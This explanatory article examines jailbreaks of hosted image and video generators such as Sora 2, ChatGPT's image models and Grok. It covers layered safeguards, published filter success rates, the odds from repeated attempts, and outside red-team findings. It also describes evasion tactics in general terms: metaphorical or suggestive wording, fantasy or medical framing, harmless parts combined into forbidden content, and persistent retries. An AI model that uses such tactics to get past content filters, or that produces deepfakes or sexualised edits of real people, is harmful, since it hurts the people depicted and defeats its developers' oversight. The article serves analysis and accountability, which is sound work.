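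OpenAI dropped the blanket rule in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the model could make pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. A plain request might now be enough to get a picture of a singer with a drink, which had once taken a jailbreak. Limits on erotic, violent and hateful pictures still applied.

OpenAI launched Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025. Within hours, Pliny posted a Sora 2 clip of a sexual scene in the style of a video game. Other users made many of the launch's other notorious videos. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes a feed full of famous cartoon characters, including Pikachu robbing a pharmacy and SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler.

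Many of those videos probably needed no jailbreak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* (2025) that OpenAI left it to copyright holders to object, though it blocked Disney's characters and some others from the start. A video of an unblocked character may infringe copyright, but making it doesn't require getting past a refusal. Pliny's clip is more likely to have bypassed a safeguard, because OpenAI did filter sexual content. Outsiders can no longer easily check this, because OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and scheduled its API to close that September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

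### The layers of a hosted generator

A hosted generator runs on the company's own servers, so the company can check a request at several points before the user sees a picture.

In ChatGPT, the chat model reads the request first and can refuse to pass it on. In some products, a language model also rewrites the request. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), on the first version of Sora, explains that this rewriting removed the names of public figures and replaced brands with generic descriptions. Removing a name helps when the name produces the likeness, but it may not help when the rest of the description fits only one famous person.

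Next, a filter checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures. It can stop a blatant request before the generator uses any computing power, but it has to predict a picture from a description. Outside red teamers who tested the first Sora got past its filter with metaphors and suggestive wording. They also found that medical, science fiction and fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more. Prompt filters also block harmless requests. Sora 2 refused Mowshowitz's request for a time lapse of the construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star, set to uplifting music.

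The generator then makes the picture. The first Sora started with something like static and removed the noise over many steps until a video remained. GPT-4o's generator is part of the chat model itself. A company can make the generator safer by removing explicit or violent pictures from its training data, as OpenAI did for Sora, or by training it to avoid forbidden output. Removing pictures has a limited effect because generators can combine things they learned separately, which is how they draw an astronaut on a horse. They can draw forbidden scenes that were never in the data in the same way.

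Finally, another filter checks the finished picture or video. It catches much of what the earlier filters miss, because clever wording in the prompt can't disguise what the picture shows. Mowshowitz quotes a user who saw this on Sora 2, where blatant requests failed before generation and subtler ones generated but then failed the review.

Video is harder to check than a still picture. The first Sora's filter for deceptive election content scanned one frame per second, so it could miss something that appeared briefly between scans. Sora 2 added sound, which OpenAI checked through transcripts, as it did with ChatGPT's voice mode. Transcripts leave out tone and any sound that isn't speech.

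### Forbidden meaning from permitted parts

An output filter can also miss what makes a video objectionable even when it analyses the whole video. Sora 2 let users record their own likeness and choose who could put it in videos. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use hers, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with big pregnant bellies, and she recognised it as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, wrote that the problem seemed intractable, because people have so many fetishes that he could hardly imagine a classifier that would protect against them all.

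Notopoulos had agreed to the use of her likeness, and depicting a pregnant woman is not forbidden. The sexual purpose became clear only from the stranger's other videos, which a filter checking one clip at a time would not consider.

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by The Guardian in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. A nudity filter will not flag a picture of a woman's hair, although the woman may feel that the edit has undressed her. Because the testers used plain requests, the results exposed a gap in what the companies had decided to forbid, which better nudity detection would not close.

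Companies can catch some combinations by giving one filter all the material. OpenAI did this for the first Sora after red teamers showed that users could turn harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deepfake videos. It had a language model consider the uploaded media, the prompt and the output together. But the material doesn't include all the context. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which can be part of a film or, with a false caption, disinformation. The user may add the caption on another site.

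### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image safeguards by rerunning thousands of conversations in which outside red teamers had tried to get forbidden pictures. With only the filters on prompts and pictures, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised the share of safe results to 97.1%, eliminating about a third of the remaining failures, but wrongful refusals more than doubled, to 14.4%.

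On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the full system wrongly refused a far smaller share of permitted requests, 0.7%. Oddly, the share of safe results was also lower, at 93.2%, so people could evidently get forbidden pictures without the red teamers' tricks.

OpenAI tested the first Sora with about 200 prompts for nudity and suggestive content. The input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the output checks raised the total to 97.59%, a difference of about one prompt.

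The tests in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) isolate the effect of the filters better. OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse, then checked whether the filters blocked the resulting videos. They blocked 95.1% of unsafe videos in the weakest category, violence and gore, and 99.7% in the strongest, self-harm. They also wrongly blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of acceptable videos. That rate was also highest for self-harm, so stricter filtering probably explains some of the success there. For sexual content without a real person's likeness, the category that presumably covers Pliny's clip, the filters blocked 96.04% of unsafe videos. About one in 25 got through, so it is unsurprising that somebody had such a clip on the first day.

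OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) separates the layers further. OpenAI tried to make the generator produce forbidden pictures in its standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating a picture. An automated grader then decided which pictures broke the rules.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
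| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Rule-breaking pictures caught by the picture filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Rule-breaking pictures caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Rule-breaking pictures caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Rule-breaking pictures missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

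Thinking mode made far fewer bad pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. But the filters missed three times as large a share of the bad pictures it did make, so the two modes were about equally safe. The filters probably missed more because safety training had removed the obvious cases and left the ones that are hard for any system to recognise.

The table also shows that the two filters together protect less than their separate scores suggest. In standard mode, the picture filter missed 12.7% of bad pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same picture 2.9% of the time. They did so 3.9% of the time, which suggests that a request that gets past one filter is somewhat more likely to get past the other. The card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, so we can't tell how often the filters block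 ordinary users' harmless requests.

OpenAI also found that an image can be dangerous because of the information it contains. It asked Images 2.0 for content such as infographics on making biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI responded by applying a biological safety policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 was at most slightly safer than Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and 1.41% with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Neither model's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. Sunburst relied heavily on filtering in the sexual category, where it gave a safe picture for only 10.4% of prompts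 and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest.

### Repeated attempts

Anyone who wants a single forbidden picture can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of attempts get past a safeguard and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so someone who spends an afternoon making 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

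Real attempts aren't independent. An average of 1% could mean that a few prompts nearly always work and the others never do, in which case repeating a bad prompt 200 times achieves nothing. But a person learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, which can raise the chance of success above the calculated figure. The company can also respond to repeated attempts. OpenAI suspends some accounts that persistently seek dangerous biological information from its image generator, and its rules for Sora allowed it to penalise users who broke them. Such penalties may do more against a patient attacker than a small improvement in the filters.

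### Outside tests in 2026

Mindgard, a British AI security company, found in 2026 that a harmless-looking prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexual and violent pictures. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the finding, identifies the model as GPT-5.4. OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against this kind of prompt, but Mindgard said it soon found ways around them.

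The people in those pictures were not real, but Mindgard had earlier got ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, Mindgard then showed the BBC a new deepfake made by another method. Pliny had a similar experience with typed jailbreaks, where a fix for one version left others working.

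Mindgard then reported that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. It gave Axios the prompt and a video demonstration, but Grok refused every time Axios' reporters tried the prompt, according to *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both could be right. If the prompt worked 1% of the time, someone who tried it 20 times would have an 82% chance of seeing only refusals. SpaceXAI might also have changed something between the two tests. But no failed replication can refute the answer "keep trying", so Mindgard would have made a stronger case by publishing how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. The company warns in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent output, but that doesn't cover a prompt that asked for neither.

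*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for an automated red teaming system that researchers at the company White Circle built and used on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. At best, 13% of the system's prompts produced a picture that human reviewers confirmed as an explicit violation. Each prompt had three attempts, so the rate per picture would be about 4.5% if the attempts were independent.

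That is well above the roughly 1% in OpenAI's own tests, but the tests measured different things. OpenAI used prepared prompts, while the White Circle system made thousands of attempts to learn what worked before the researchers measured its success rate, so that rate is closer to what a practised attacker might achieve. The researchers said they coordinated with the affected companies before publication and withheld the successful prompts.

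Kharlapenko and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that many earlier attacks hardly worked. Published studies had reported success rates against DALL-E 3 as high as 86%. When the researchers reran several of the methods, they found that the software used to judge the pictures often flagged harmless ones as explicit and missed real violations. In one rerun, the method's original detector counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes, but a better-calibrated judge accepted only 3 of 990 pictures. Under the stricter standard, success rates that had been reported at up to about 30% fell close to zero.

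The new measurements also have weaknesses, because members of the research team labelled the pictures themselves and agreed only moderately about nudity and less about hate, suicide and violence. The finding is also a reason for some caution about OpenAI's cards, since automated graders decided which pictures counted as unsafe. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture, which reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones.

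### Who answers for a deepfake

When VentureBeat asked about the Swift pictures, Pliny replied by asking whether the prompter, the company that made the model or the model itself is responsible if a user asks for an unnamed celebrity and the result looks like a real one.

The prompter is easiest to blame when they meant to make the picture. Someone who names a real person, rewrites the request after each refusal and posts the result has chosen the harm at every stage. Companies' rules reflect this, and OpenAI, for example, prohibits using another person's likeness without permission. Pliny's example is harder because the user might not have wanted any particular face, and it is hard to blame someone for a likeness they neither requested nor noticed. That excuse no longer applies once they see whom the picture resembles and share it anyway. It is also weak for a jailbreaker, who picks innocent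 words because of what they will produce.

The company has more control than any single user. It chooses the training data, decides which pictures to forbid, sets the filters and can inspect every picture before releasing it. It also knows from its own tests that some forbidden pictures will get through. The campaign group Ekō criticized OpenAI in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*. Its researchers used teenagers' accounts to make videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm, and the group called on regulators to act. The researchers were looking for failures, and a few examples don't show how common those failures are, but OpenAI had promised extra protection for teenagers. Axios also mentions a lawsuit alleging that Grok created sexual deepfakes of children.

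OpenAI has never claimed that its safeguards are complete. It wrote in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that "safety is never finished". No filter can catch everything without also refusing a great deal of legitimate work, so treating every failure as negligence would be unreasonable. A fairer test is whether the company fixed weaknesses it knew about, and how quickly. By that test, a deepfake made with a method that researchers had already reported is harder to excuse than one made with a new method.

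Holding the model responsible for the picture would mostly help the user and the company avoid blame, and a model can't compensate the person shown. Responsibility also normally requires some understanding of what one is doing. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, said that AI lacks a human understanding of morality, intent and context. The best argument for holding the model responsible is that it supplied the face, which neither the user nor the company had specified.

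Pliny's list leaves out the businesses that distribute these tools. In Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), researchers posing as a 13-year-old boy found 135 apps in Apple's and Google's app stores that could undress people in photos or put them in sexual videos. Together, the apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Apple and Google prohibit such apps, but the ones they removed kept working on phones that already had them.
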